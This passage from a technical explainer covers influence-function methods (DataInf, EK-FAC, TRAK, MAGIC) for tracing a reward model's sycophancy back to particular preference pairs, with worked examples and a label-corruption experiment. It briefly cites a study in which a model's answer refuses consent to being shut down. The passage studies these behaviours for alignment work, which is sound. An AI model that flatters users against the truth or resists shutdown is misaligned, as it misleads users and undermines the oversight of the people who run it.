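The factor $1-p_i$ is larger when the trained model gives the label a lower probability. It is 0.05 for a label with a predicted probability of 95% and 0.8 for one with 20%, so, all else equal, the second label has sixteen times the influence of the first. A list of the most influential pairs will therefore tend to contain exceptions and labelling mistakes, while the many ordinary pairs that established a trend each get a low score. A pair with a low score may still have moved the parameters a lot early in training, when $p_i$ was still near 0.5, because the formula uses only the gradient at the end.

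The difference $u_i$ matters as well. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) showed that the size of a pair's gradient depends on the distance between the model's internal representations of the two responses. Among pairs that the model got equally wrong, gradients still grew with this distance. Pairs that tested reasoning, where the responses may differ by a single mistake, had the smallest gradients on average. Many sycophantic errors would produce pairs like this, such as two polite answers that differ only in whether they give 18 − 12 as 5 or 6.

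A pair with a small gradient can still have a large influence, because the inverse Hessian can compensate. Suppose a linear reward model is trained on pairs of responses that differ only in how much they agree with the user, and all these differences become ten times smaller. Each gradient becomes ten times smaller, but the curvature becomes a hundred times smaller, and the model learns a weight ten times larger. Removing a pair then changes the score gap between two such responses by exactly as much as before. This holds only if the model is trained all the way to the minimum, since a model that stops earlier may never fully learn from pairs with small gradients.

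The same ingredients give the effect of changing a label. Koh and Liang treat a change to a training example as moving weight gradually from the original version to the altered one, so their formula covers discrete changes too. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses changes the pair gradient from $-(1-p_i)u_i$ to $p_i u_i$, a difference of exactly $u_i$. The predicted change in the target is

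$$\Delta m_{\text{flip}} \approx -\nabla m^\top H^{-1} u_i = -\frac{\mathcal{I}(i)}{1-p_i}$$

The predicted change from relabelling a pair does not include the surprise factor, so a well-fitted pair can rank low for removal and high for relabelling. Someone who plans to correct labels should rank pairs by the predicted change from relabelling, which requires no extra gradient computations.

### Target quantities for sycophancy

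The formula works for any differentiable $m$. Take a prompt $x$ with a false claim in it, a sycophantic answer $y_s$ that endorses the claim, and a truthful answer $y_t$ that corrects it. One possible target is the log-probability of the sycophantic answer:

$$m_1 = \log \pi_\theta(y_s|x)$$

Grosse and colleagues used a target of this kind. In one example, the prompt is a request for an assistant to consent to being shut down, and the answer is a refusal. They searched for the pretraining text that had contributed most to the refusal. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top results mostly shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top results were related to the answer in theme, such as a passage about a man struggling to survive in a desert.

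Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, object that a behaviour such as sycophancy can take many forms, so a single answer is too narrow a target and favours training examples with similar wording. The results for the larger model suggest that scale reduces this problem. Still, a preference pair that only teaches the model to begin answers with "You're right" could get a high score for sycophancy. For a reward model, the counterpart of $m_1$ would be the raw score of $y_s$, which is a poor target because the training data determine scores only up to a constant.

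The margin between the two answers avoids both the arbitrary constant and some of the dependence on wording:

$$m_2 = r(x,y_s) - r(x,y_t)$$

For a policy, the log-probabilities of the two answers replace the scores. An effect that raises both equally cancels out. Any other difference between the answers can still affect the result, so if the sycophantic answer is also shorter, pairs in which the shorter answer was preferred will appear to favour sycophancy. The two answers should therefore match in everything except whether they endorse the claim.

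The target can also be the loss on a set of comparisons in which the truthful answer is the preferred one:

$$m_3 = \sum_k -\log\sigma\big(r(x_k,y_{t,k}) - r(x_k,y_{s,k})\big)$$

Min and colleagues used this target with 171 comparisons whose chosen responses were helpful and objective. A higher loss means that the reward model favours sycophancy more. The gradient of $m_3$ is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual margins. Each weight is the probability that the model gives to the sycophantic answer, so comparisons that the model already gets right by a wide margin have little effect. Using many prompts makes the wording of any one answer less important, but any other trait that the preferred answers share still affects the scores. Min and colleagues use this effect to search for labels that reward length, by applying the same method to a set of comparisons that favour concise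 answers.

If the model always gives its most probable answer, a measured flip rate, such as the sycophantic agreement rate, gives every pair a score of zero. If the model samples its answers, the expected rate is smooth, but it depends on the probability of every possible reply and can only be estimated. When the reply is an option letter, the total probability of the wrong letters is a convenient substitute. Otherwise, a margin or a loss has to replace the rate.

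Koh and Liang had a related problem with a training loss that has a corner. Influence scores computed directly from it considerably overestimated the effects of removing examples. When they smoothed the corner slightly for the influence calculation, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the results of retraining. They smoothed the training loss rather than the target, so this only suggests that a smooth target would work too. A substitute can also change while the flip rate stays the same. For example, if the margin in favour of the truthful answer falls from 3 to 2, the model still gives the truthful answer.

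### A worked example

Suppose a reward model scores an answer as

$$r = w_q\,q + w_a\,a$$

where $q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $a$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The training data contain 80 pairs. In 40 of them the responses differ only in quality, and annotators chose the better one 30 times. In the other 40 they differ only in agreement, and annotators chose the agreeing one 30 times.

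Each pair involves only one of the weights, so the loss splits into two separate parts. The agreement part is

$$-30\log\sigma(w_a) - 10\log\sigma(-w_a)$$

It is smallest when $\sigma(w_a) = 30/40$, which gives $w_a = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$. The same calculation gives $w_q = \ln 3$. A wrong answer that agrees with the user ($q=0$, $a=1$) and a correct answer that contradicts the user ($q=1$, $a=0$) therefore get the same score, even though no annotator compared a sycophantic answer with a truthful one.

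The estimated effect of removing a pair is its gradient divided by the total curvature. Each agreement pair contributes $0.75 \times 0.25 = 0.1875$ to the curvature, so the 40 pairs contribute 7.5 in total. A pair that favours agreement has a gradient of $-0.25$, and one that opposes it has a gradient of $+0.75$. Removing one agreement-favouring pair should therefore change $w_a$ by $-0.25/7.5 = -0.0333$. We can also calculate the exact change, because the optimal weight is the logarithm of the number of pairs favouring agreement divided by the number opposing it. With 29 pairs against 10, $w_a$ becomes $\ln 2.9$, a change of $-0.0339$.

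| Change to the agreement pairs | New split | Estimated change in $w_a$ | Exact change in $w_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 1 favouring pair | 29 to 10 | −0.0333 | −0.0339 |
| Flip 1 favouring pair | 29 to 11 | −0.133 | −0.129 |
| Remove 10 favouring pairs | 20 to 10 | −0.333 | −0.405 |
| Remove 1 opposing pair | 30 to 9 | +0.100 | +0.105 |
| Remove 5 opposing pairs | 30 to 5 | +0.500 | +0.693 |
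| Remove 9 opposing pairs | 30 to 1 | +0.900 | +2.303 |
| Remove all 10 opposing pairs | 30 to 0 | +1.000 | No finite answer |

For single pairs, the estimates are within about 5% of the exact values. Flipping a favouring pair has about four times the effect of removing it, as expected for a label that the model predicts with 75% confidence.

The influence scores for sycophancy are less obvious. Let the target be the loss on one new comparison that the truthful answer should win, $-\log\sigma(w_q - w_a)$. Its gradient is $+0.5$ for $w_a$ and $-0.5$ for $w_q$, which gives four different scores:

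| Pairs | Number | Influence score of each |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator chose the agreeing response | 30 | +0.0167 |
| Annotator chose the disagreeing response | 10 | −0.0500 |
| Annotator chose the better response | 30 | −0.0167 |
| Annotator chose the worse response | 10 | +0.0500 |

The ten pairs that contribute most to sycophancy are those in which the annotator chose the worse of two responses that agree with the user equally. These mistakes lower the weight on quality, which is the only thing that counteracts the weight on agreement. Each has three times the influence of a pair that directly rewards agreement. Someone who searched the data for flattery would miss them. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers sometimes failed to recognise the correct answer, so they could have produced such pairs.

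The 80 scores add up to zero, as they always do at the exact minimum of an unpenalised loss, because the gradients of all the pairs cancel there. The scores therefore can't be read as shares of the model's total sycophancy.

### When the linear estimate breaks down

The estimate is a linear approximation around the trained model, so it doesn't account for changes in the curvature of the loss. Removing agreement-favouring pairs lowers the curvature, so $w_a$ moves further than predicted. Flipping their labels instead keeps every pair in the data, and each pair contributes slightly more curvature as $w_a$ falls toward zero, so the weight moves slightly less than predicted.

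A more accurate method, the single Newton step, recalculates the Hessian without the removed pairs. For removing ten favouring pairs, it gives $-2.5/5.625 = -0.444$, which overshoots the exact value of $-0.405$ but is closer than the linear estimate of $-0.333$. Researchers rarely use it on large models because it needs a new inverse Hessian for every group of pairs, whereas influence functions reuse the same one.

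Neither method works when all ten opposing pairs are removed. The remaining 30 pairs all favour agreement, so the loss keeps falling as $w_a$ grows and has no minimum. The linear estimate puts $w_a$ at about 2.1, which means the reward model would prefer the sycophantic answer to the truthful one with a probability of 73%. The actual probability would approach 100% as training continued. Developers often add a penalty for large weights, which keeps the exact weight finite but doesn't make the estimate accurate. With a penalty of $0.05\,w_a^2$, the exact weight after removal is about 4.2, while the estimate is still about 2.1.

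Influence scores also add up, so the estimated effect of removing a group is the sum of the estimates for its members, but true effects don't add up this way. Removing ten favouring pairs one at a time, and restoring each before removing the next, gives ten exact changes that add up to $-0.339$, while removing all ten together gives a change of $-0.405$. Retraining the model once for every pair would not remove this gap.

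Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters in practice in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*. They trained logistic regressions on five datasets and removed groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. To make the test hard, they chose groups whose members were similar or pushed the model in the same direction. The estimated effects were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 with the actual effects. Removing ten favouring pairs fits this pattern. Koh and colleagues proved that underestimation also arises when a group consists of identical copies, as these ten pairs do, but they also constructed counterexamples in which the pattern fails. In logistic regression, the scores therefore seem more useful for deciding which groups of pairs to investigate than for predicting how much removing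 them would reduce sycophancy.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how the error grows. They studied logistic regression on random data with $n$ examples and $d$ parameters, from which $k$ examples are removed at random. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the average distance between the influence estimate and the Newton step is of order

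$$\frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}$$

The actual change in the parameters is of order $\sqrt{kd}/n$ in this setting, so the gap relative to that change is roughly $(k+d)/n$. Influence estimates are therefore reliable when the number of removed examples and the number of parameters are both small compared with the dataset size.

The proof assumes that $k$ and $d$ are both much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$, and reward models are far outside this range. Min and colleagues trained on 15,000 pairs, for which $\sqrt{n}$ is about 122. Even with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only small added matrices, their model had 42 million trainable parameters. A model with so many more parameters than pairs can usually fit every label, and then the unpenalised loss has no minimum, just as with the split of 30 to 0. The trained parameters depend on when training stops and on any penalty, and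 the derivation includes neither.

Where retraining takes little compute, the linear estimate can select candidates for an exact test. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this for Chatbot Arena's rankings in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*. They used the estimate to find the votes whose removal would most narrow the gap between two closely ranked models, then deleted those votes and refitted the ranking. Removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first, because the leading models were almost tied.

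The same thing happens in the worked example, where the sycophantic and truthful answers are tied. Removing one agreement-favouring pair lowers the probability of preferring the sycophantic answer only from 50% to 49.2%, but the truthful answer then wins any test that picks the higher-scoring answer. Huang and colleagues could confirm each result by refitting the ranking, because a Bradley-Terry ranking has only one parameter per model. Checking a dataset of about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop-class processor. Refitting rules out false alarms, but the method can still miss influential groups that the linear estimate fails to identify.

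## Approximations that make the calculation feasible

An influence score depends on the inverse of the Hessian, which has one row and one column for every trainable parameter. For a reward model with 8 billion trainable parameters, the Hessian has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries and takes up about 256 exabytes at 4 bytes per entry. LoRA reduces the number of trainable parameters, but the Hessian is still too large to invert in practice. The reward model that Min and colleagues trained has 42 million LoRA parameters, so its Hessian would fill 7 petabytes. Inverting it would take about $7 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, or more than two years at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

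The formula needs only the product $s = H^{-1}\nabla m$, a vector with one entry per parameter, not the inverse itself. The score of pair $i$ is then $-s \cdot g_i$. As Grosse and colleagues point out, researchers can compute $s$ once for each target and reuse it for every training example. The remaining computationally demanding steps are approximating $s$ and computing a gradient for every pair.

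### Making the curvature invertible

Most methods first replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix. Write $\Delta_i$ for the score gap of pair $i$ and $u_i$ for its gradient, as before. The Hessian of the Bradley-Terry loss on this pair is

$$\nabla^2 \ell_i = p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i u_i^\top - (1-p_i)\,\nabla^2 \Delta_i$$

The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the first term and drops the second, which depends on the second derivatives of the reward model with respect to its parameters. The second term is zero for a linear model and small for pairs that the model fits well. Without the second term, the curvature is never negative. Damping with a constant $\lambda$ then guarantees that the matrix is invertible.

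These changes also alter what the calculation estimates. Grosse and colleagues explain that the damped Gauss-Newton formula approximates a small adjustment of the trained model. The adjustment makes the model fit one example better or worse, with a penalty for moving its parameters or outputs away from where training left them. This adjustment is well defined even if training stopped early, but it isn't the same as retraining from scratch.

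### Gradient dot products, TracIn and LESS

The cheapest approximation leaves the curvature out and scores each pair by $-\nabla m \cdot g_i$. This is the change in the target, per unit of learning rate, from one step of gradient descent on that pair alone. TracIn, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, adds up such steps over checkpoints saved during training:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(i) = -\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla m(\theta_t)\cdot g_i(\theta_t)$$

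where $\theta_t$ are the parameters at checkpoint $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate. TracIn gives credit to pairs that taught the model something early and that it later fitted well, which a score based only on the final gradient tends to miss. It requires a pass over the data for every checkpoint, and it ignores how training on other pairs later undoes or amplifies each step.

Changing the earlier worked example shows what can go wrong without curvature. Suppose there are still 40 agreement pairs, 30 of them favouring agreement, but now there are 400 quality pairs, and annotators chose the better response in 300 of them. Both weights are still $\ln 3$, but the curvature is now 75 for quality and still 7.5 for agreement. The weight on quality is fitted to ten times as many pairs as the weight on agreement, so one mistaken label affects it less. The exact influence formula gives an agreement-favouring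 pair a score of 0.0167 and a quality mistake a score of 0.005. The dot product, which ignores curvature, gives them 0.125 and 0.375, so it ranks all 100 quality mistakes above all 30 agreement-favouring pairs.

Grosse and colleagues found that dot products had a similar weakness when used on a language model with 810 million parameters. The training sequences with the highest dot products were not noticeably related to the text they were supposed to explain, while the top sequences under a curvature-based method clearly shared words with it.

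LESS (Xia et al., 2024), a method for selecting fine-tuning data, adjusts the gradients for the optimizer. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which divides each parameter's update by the typical recent size of its gradient. Parameters with consistently large gradients therefore move less in proportion to those gradients. LESS applies this adjustment to the training gradients, projects them onto a smaller number of random directions, and compares them with the target gradient at several checkpoints. The adjustment works like a crude curvature correction that treats every parameter separately.

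LESS also uses cosine similarity instead of the dot product, so that short examples with large gradients don't dominate. For preference pairs, this largely removes the factor $1-p_i$, which changes only the length of a pair's gradient. A pair with a surprising label then scores about the same as one with an expected label if their gradients point in the same direction. This could be useful for finding pairs that established a trend, but the score is a poor estimate of the effect of removing a pair.

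### Solving for one target at a time

Iterative methods keep the curvature but never write the matrix down. Finding $s$ is equivalent to minimising

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,s^\top (H+\lambda I)\,s - \nabla m^\top s$$

and each step requires only the product of $H$ with a vector, which costs about as much as a few gradient computations. The conjugate gradient method chooses each search direction so that a new step doesn't spoil the progress of earlier ones.

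*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) applied conjugate gradients to a reward model. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias trained 1.2 million LoRA parameters on top of Llama-3.2-1B, using about 8,500 pairs of summaries, and solved a separate linear system for each of 100 validation pairs. Because they then averaged the scores, a single solve for the average validation gradient would in principle have given the same ranking with a hundredth of the computation spent on solving.

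Fein and Aranguiz-Dias's solver also drew a fresh sample of 20 training examples at every step. Conjugate gradients rely on the matrix staying the same from step to step, so Grosse and colleagues call the method inherently full-batch. The solver used the full Hessian with a damping of 0.01, which makes the problem well behaved only if no direction has negative curvature beyond that amount. The resulting influence scores agreed strongly with plain dot products on which pairs were most harmful, but hardly better than chance on which were most helpful. Curvature may explain the disagreement, but an inaccurate solver could have caused some of it.

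LiSSA, another iterative method, works with small batches by design. It starts from $s_0 = \nabla m$ and repeats

$$s_j = \nabla m + \big(I - (G+\lambda I)\big)\,s_{j-1}$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix, scaled so that the updates converge. The two main tests of LiSSA reached different verdicts. Grosse and colleagues found it about as accurate as their own, much faster method. In *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023), its scores were unstable and sometimes less accurate than plain dot products. Kwon and colleagues ran only 10 iterations, though, and LiSSA often needs thousands, so their result mostly shows that it performs badly on a small budget.

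### EK-FAC

EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) fits a compact approximation of the curvature once and reuses it for every target, whereas iterative methods have to start again each time. Grosse and colleagues used it to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The method exploits the structure of a neural network layer. Take a layer whose weight matrix has $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs. For one token (a word or word fragment), the gradient for this matrix is the product of two vectors: the input activations $a$ and the gradient $\delta$ at the outputs. The curvature for the layer is therefore an average over tokens:

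$$G_{\text{layer}} = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A \otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which builds a large matrix by multiplying each entry of one matrix by all of another. The approximation would be exact if activations and output gradients were independent. The inverse of $A \otimes S$ is $A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$, so only the two smaller matrices need to be inverted. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, while $A$ and $S$ together have 34 million.

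The approximation described so far is K-FAC. EK-FAC keeps the axes given by the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$ but measures the curvature along each one directly from the full gradients. This partly corrects for the independence assumption and for correlations between tokens. Damping then adds $\lambda$ to each measured curvature.

EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers. For a layer with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, it stores $M/P + P/M + 1$ times as many numbers as the layer has weights, which is 3 times as many for a square layer and 5.25 times for a layer whose output is four times as wide as its input. To save memory in their largest models, Grosse and colleagues also divided each layer into blocks and ignored the interactions between them. For simplicity, they computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of a language model's parameters, and treated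 the attention weights as fixed. They studied only pretraining data, so their results don't cover preference training.

The derivation does not rule out a reward model. The curvature estimate requires labels sampled from the model's own predictions, so for preference pairs one would draw the winner with probability $\sigma(\Delta_i)$ instead of using the recorded label. Kowal and colleagues used EK-FAC to attribute behaviour in LoRA-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and reported that 1,000 training examples took 1,161 seconds. At that rate, the 260,000 preference pairs for OLMo-3-7B would take about three and a half days, or longer if the two responses in each pair count as separate examples.

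### DataInf

DataInf, the method that Kwon and colleagues proposed, replaces both the iterations and the matrix factors with a formula. It needs three simplifications.

First, DataInf builds the curvature from the gradients themselves, as the average of $g_i g_i^\top$. For a preference pair, this gives $u_i u_i^\top$ a weight of $(1-p_i)^2$, whereas the Gauss-Newton matrix gives it $p_i(1-p_i)$. The two weights agree on average if the model's predicted probabilities match how often the labels occur, but they can differ a lot for a single pair. With $p_i = 0.95$ the DataInf weight is 19 times too small, and with $p_i = 0.2$ it is four times too large. An overfitted reward model is confident about almost all its training pairs, so DataInf would underestimate its curvature.

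Second, like EK-FAC, DataInf treats each layer separately. Third, it swaps two operations. The exact formula averages the curvature over all pairs and then inverts the result, while DataInf inverts the damped curvature of each pair and then averages the inverses. These aren't the same. The numbers 1 and 9 have an average of 5, whose inverse is 0.2, but their inverses average 0.56. The swap helps because the damped curvature of a single pair has a simple exact inverse. With $v$ for the target gradient, the score for one layer becomes

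$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{DataInf}}(k) = \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{(v\cdot g_i)(g_i\cdot g_k)}{\lambda + \|g_i\|^2} - v\cdot g_k\right)$$

The last term is the plain gradient dot product, and the sum corrects it for directions that the gradients of other pairs also cover. The formula uses only dot products, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas the computation for exact inversion grows with the cube of layer size. On one text-classification dataset, Kwon and colleagues computed 4,500 influence scores in 13 seconds, compared with 70 seconds for LiSSA and 11,279 seconds for the exact formula.

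Kwon and colleagues proved that the error from the swap grows at most with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, if the gradients and the damping stay bounded. Doubling the LoRA rank doubles the number of parameters, so it quadruples this worst case. In their tests on RoBERTa-large, a model small enough for the exact calculation, accuracy generally fell as the rank rose from 1 to 4. In one of the rank-1 tests, DataInf correlated at 0.64 with the exact scores, compared with 0.50 for dot products and 0.45 for LiSSA. A correlation of 0.64 still leaves more than half of the variation in the exact scores unexplained. Min and colleagues used rank 16 on an 8-billion-parameter model, where nobody can compute the exact scores for comparison.

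The formula has another limit that follows from simple algebra. DataInf multiplies the target gradient by $\frac{1}{\lambda}(I - C)$, where

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{g_i g_i^\top}{\lambda+\|g_i\|^2}$$

The eigenvalues of $C$ measure how much DataInf discounts each direction relative to the dot product. They are nonnegative and sum to less than 1, so DataInf can discount at most one direction per layer by more than half. The exact damped inverse can do so for thousands of directions, so DataInf loses most of the curvature correction in a large layer.

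In practice, discounting a few directions may be enough. Kwon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B-chat, the largest language model in their tests, on ten types of math word problems and checked whether each test problem's most helpful training examples were of the same type. About 26% were when ranked by dot products, compared with almost all when ranked by DataInf. DataInf probably removed a strong component that most gradients shared, such as one reflecting the format of the answers. Sharing a type is only a proxy for influence, though, and these problem types were much easier to tell apart than sycophantic and merely agreeable responses.

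### How damping changes the ranking

Damping affects directions with little curvature the most. In the modified worked example, an agreement-favouring pair should score 3.33 times as high as a quality mistake. Grosse and colleagues and Kwon and colleagues both set $\lambda$ to a tenth of the average curvature in a layer. With that setting, the approximations give the following ratios:

| Method | Score of an agreement-favouring pair relative to a quality mistake |
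|---|---|
| Exact inverse, no damping | 3.33 |
| Exact inverse, standard damping | 2.27 |
| DataInf, standard damping | 1.67 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.33 |

As $\lambda$ grows, the damped inverse approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ranking approaches the one given by the dot product. In this example, the order flips when $\lambda$ is about six times the standard setting. Damping favours pairs that push the parameters in the same directions as much of the other data, because it reduces the correction for how strongly those data already constrain the parameters. If sycophantic agreement depends on a small part of the dataset, heavy damping could lower the ranking of the responsible pairs. A ranking that changes little across several values of $\lambda$ would be more trustworthy than one computed only at the default.

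### Storing the gradients

Even with a formula that is quick to compute, the method needs a gradient for every pair. This is the main obstacle in pretraining. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing gradients for a whole pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining itself, and repeating this for every target would be infeasible. They therefore compressed the target vectors $s$ enough to hold hundreds of them in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. They also tried searching only 10,000 sequences that shared rare words with the target, but this excludes examples that influence a behaviour without resembling it.

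Preference datasets are small enough for the opposite approach, which is to compress the training gradients and keep them. In the reward model of Min and colleagues, each gradient has 41,947,136 numbers and takes up 160 MB. For 100,000 pairs that comes to 15.6 TB. They reduced each gradient to 65,536 numbers, or 256 KB, and the whole set to 24.4 GB, with a method called OPORP (one permutation, one random projection). It has three steps:

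1. Shuffle the entries of the gradient, in the same order for every pair.
2. Multiply each entry by a random sign, +1 or −1, again the same for every pair.
3. Divide the result into 65,536 bins of about 640 entries and add up each bin.

This compression preserves dot products on average. The dot product of two compressed gradients multiplies each entry by its counterpart in the other gradient, where the random signs cancel, and by the other entries in the same bin, where the random signs make the products average to zero. The remaining noise in cosine similarity is typically $1/\sqrt{65{,}536}$, or about 0.004. If the true cosine similarity between two gradients is smaller in magnitude than this, a single comparison between them is mostly noise. Min and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between compressed and uncompressed DataInf scores in their sycophancy experiment, so the compression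 itself seems to distort the scores little.

Compression also saves time. For 100,000 training pairs and 1,000 validation pairs, compression took 11.1 hours and the influence calculation took 92.3 seconds. Ordinary DataInf took 28.8 hours because it can't store the full gradients and has to compute them at least twice. The time saved grows with the number of targets. For example, separate scores for sycophantic agreement and praise can use the same compressed training gradients, so the second target adds only its own validation gradients and a minute or two of arithmetic.

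Stored gradients also make DataInf's swap less necessary. The exact inverse of the same damped matrix can be written using only dot products between training gradients. The 15,000 pairs in the sycophancy experiment give a table of 225 million dot products, and a single GPU can solve a system of that size quickly. Using the exact inverse would remove the swap's error, which may well be larger than the error from compression. This matters more because OPORP mixes all the layers into one vector, so DataInf can heavily discount only one direction in the whole model, rather than one in each layer.

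### What LoRA gradients leave out

All these savings depend on LoRA, which keeps the original weights frozen. If the developers trained the reward model with LoRA, ignoring the frozen weights omits nothing, because they would have stayed the same whichever pairs were in the data. But if the developers trained all the weights, researchers who use LoRA are scoring a substitute model trained on the same pairs. The scores then leave out any effect the pairs could have on the original through weights that the substitute never changes.

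LoRA also makes dot products somewhat arbitrary. It represents the change to a weight matrix as a product $BA$ of two small matrices. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ leaves the model unchanged but changes the gradients for both matrices, and therefore the dot products between pairs. An exact inverse would compensate for this, but damped methods do so only partly, and dot products alone don't do so at all.

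Some researchers reduce the computation further by calculating influence through the last layer alone. This is easy for a reward model, whose last layer is a linear function of the model's final activations. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in language models is spread about evenly across the layers on average, with the more abstract connections concentrated in the middle layers. A last-layer score would therefore probably be better at finding pairs with similar wording than pairs that teach deference in general.

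### TRAK for preference pairs

In *TRAK*, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) instead replaced the neural network with a logistic regression that behaves like it near the trained parameters, then used a standard formula for attribution in logistic regression. They developed the method for classifiers, but it carries over easily to the Bradley-Terry loss, because that is already the loss of a logistic regression on the score gap.

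The first step is to linearise the score gap around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$\Delta_i(\theta) \approx \Delta_i(\hat\theta) + u_i^\top(\theta - \hat\theta)$$

The reward model is now a logistic regression in which the input for pair $i$ is $u_i$ and every label is "chosen". The standard formula is the single Newton step, which gives the effect of including pair $i$ on the target:

$$\tau(i) = \frac{(1-p_i)\,\nabla m^\top K^{-1}u_i}{1 - p_i(1-p_i)\,u_i^\top K^{-1}u_i}, \qquad K = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,u_j u_j^\top$$

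The numerator is the earlier influence score, with the Gauss-Newton matrix as the curvature. The denominator corrects for the curvature lost by removing the pair. In the original worked example, removing one agreement-favouring pair changes $w_a$ by an estimated −0.0333 without this correction and −0.0342 with it. The corrected estimate is slightly closer to the exact change of −0.0339.

The second step makes this affordable. A random matrix $P$ projects each $u_i$ onto $k$ dimensions, giving $\phi_i = P^\top u_i$, and projects the target gradient in the same way to give $\phi_m$. TRAK also drops the denominator and the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$, which leaves

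$$\tau_{\text{TRAK}}(i) = (1-p_i)\,\phi_m^\top\Big(\sum_j \phi_j\phi_j^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi_i$$

The matrix to invert now has only $k$ rows. With $k = 4{,}096$ it has 17 million entries and fits easily in memory. Unlike DataInf, TRAK inverts the summed matrix, so it can discount any number of the remaining directions. It gives the correct ratio of 3.33 in the modified worked example because the weights it drops are equal there. In a real reward model the weights differ. A pair with $p_j = 0.5$ should contribute about five times as much curvature as one with $p_j = 0.95$, but TRAK weights them equally. The projection must also have fewer dimensions than there are pairs, or the matrix can't be inverted without damping.

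The third step is to average over several separately trained models. Two reward models trained on the same pairs in a different order can yield different estimates of which pairs mattered, and averaging keeps what the estimates have in common. The result describes the training procedure more than any particular model. This is useful for cleaning a dataset before the next training run, but less useful for explaining why a particular released assistant is sycophantic.

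For the same DPO-trained policy, $\beta \log\rho_c - \beta\log\rho_r$ replaces the score gap, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. Park and colleagues report that, on an image classifier and on BERT-base, TRAK matched methods that require thousands of training runs while using 100 to 1,000 times less computation. The largest text-generating model they studied had 300 million parameters, far fewer than a modern assistant. They have released their code, as have Kwon and colleagues and Min and colleagues.

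### Differentiating through training

All the methods so far approximate what training does, but it is also possible to differentiate the training run itself. Suppose training consists of $T$ steps of gradient descent, in which pair $i$ has weight $w_i$ in the loss. The chain rule gives the exact effect of that weight on the final target:

$$\frac{dm}{dw_i} = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \eta_t\,\nabla m(\theta_T)^\top \big(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1}\big)\cdots\big(I-\eta_{t+1}H_{t+1}\big)\,g_i(\theta_t)$$

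where $H_t$ is the Hessian at step $t$. Each term starts with the push that pair $i$ gave at one step and follows it through the rest of training. The factors in brackets describe how later steps shrink, grow or redirect that push.

Several earlier methods are special cases of this formula. It becomes TracIn if we replace every bracket with the identity matrix and measure the target gradient at step $t$ instead of at the end. If the Hessian and the pair's gradient stay constant and training continues until it converges, the sum becomes $H^{-1}g_i$, which gives the ordinary influence function.

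The formula also suggests setting the damping $\lambda$ to about $1/(\eta T)$. In a direction with almost no curvature, the undamped inverse is very large, but $T$ steps with a learning rate of $\eta$ can move the parameters only about $\eta T$ times the gradient. This value of $\lambda$ imposes the same limit. The standard setting, a tenth of the average curvature, doesn't depend on the length of training, so it could be too strong for one model and too weak for another.

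MAGIC, which Ilyas and Engstrom introduced in 2025, computes this kind of derivative exactly by working backwards through the training run. It needs the parameters at every step, but storing them all would take far too much space, so it saves a smaller number of checkpoints and recomputes the rest. This works only if the run can be reproduced with the same data order and random numbers. One backward pass scores all the training examples, but each new target needs its own pass, which takes several times as much compute as training the model.

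That is a lot of computation for a large assistant, but it may be acceptable for a LoRA reward model. Min and colleagues trained on 15,000 pairs for four epochs, which takes 60,000 pair gradients, fewer than the 100,000 they compressed in 11.1 hours. Computing the exact derivative for one sycophancy target would then probably take a day or two on similar hardware. This would remove the errors from damping, simplified curvature and assuming that training has converged. The result would still be a derivative, though, so it can mispredict the effect of removing many pairs at once.

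## Finding sycophancy-favouring labels in reward-model data

Exact influence scores are infeasible to compute for a large reward model, so researchers test the approximations indirectly. They deliberately corrupt some of the training labels, train a model on the result, and check whether the corrupted labels rank near the top. Min and colleagues ran this test for sycophancy with their compressed version of DataInf, then repeated the search on the annotators' original labels.

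### Planting a bias toward sycophancy

Min and colleagues sampled 15,000 preference pairs from helpful-online, a subset of HH-RLHF. They chose it because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning tend to be more sycophantic. GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro rated each response for sycophancy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the two ratings were averaged to give its score. In a pilot study, two researchers also rated 100 responses. The language models' ratings correlated at 0.56 with the researchers' ratings, which correlated at 0.62 with each other. The scores are therefore nearly as reliable as a person's, although people don't agree very well on sycophancy.

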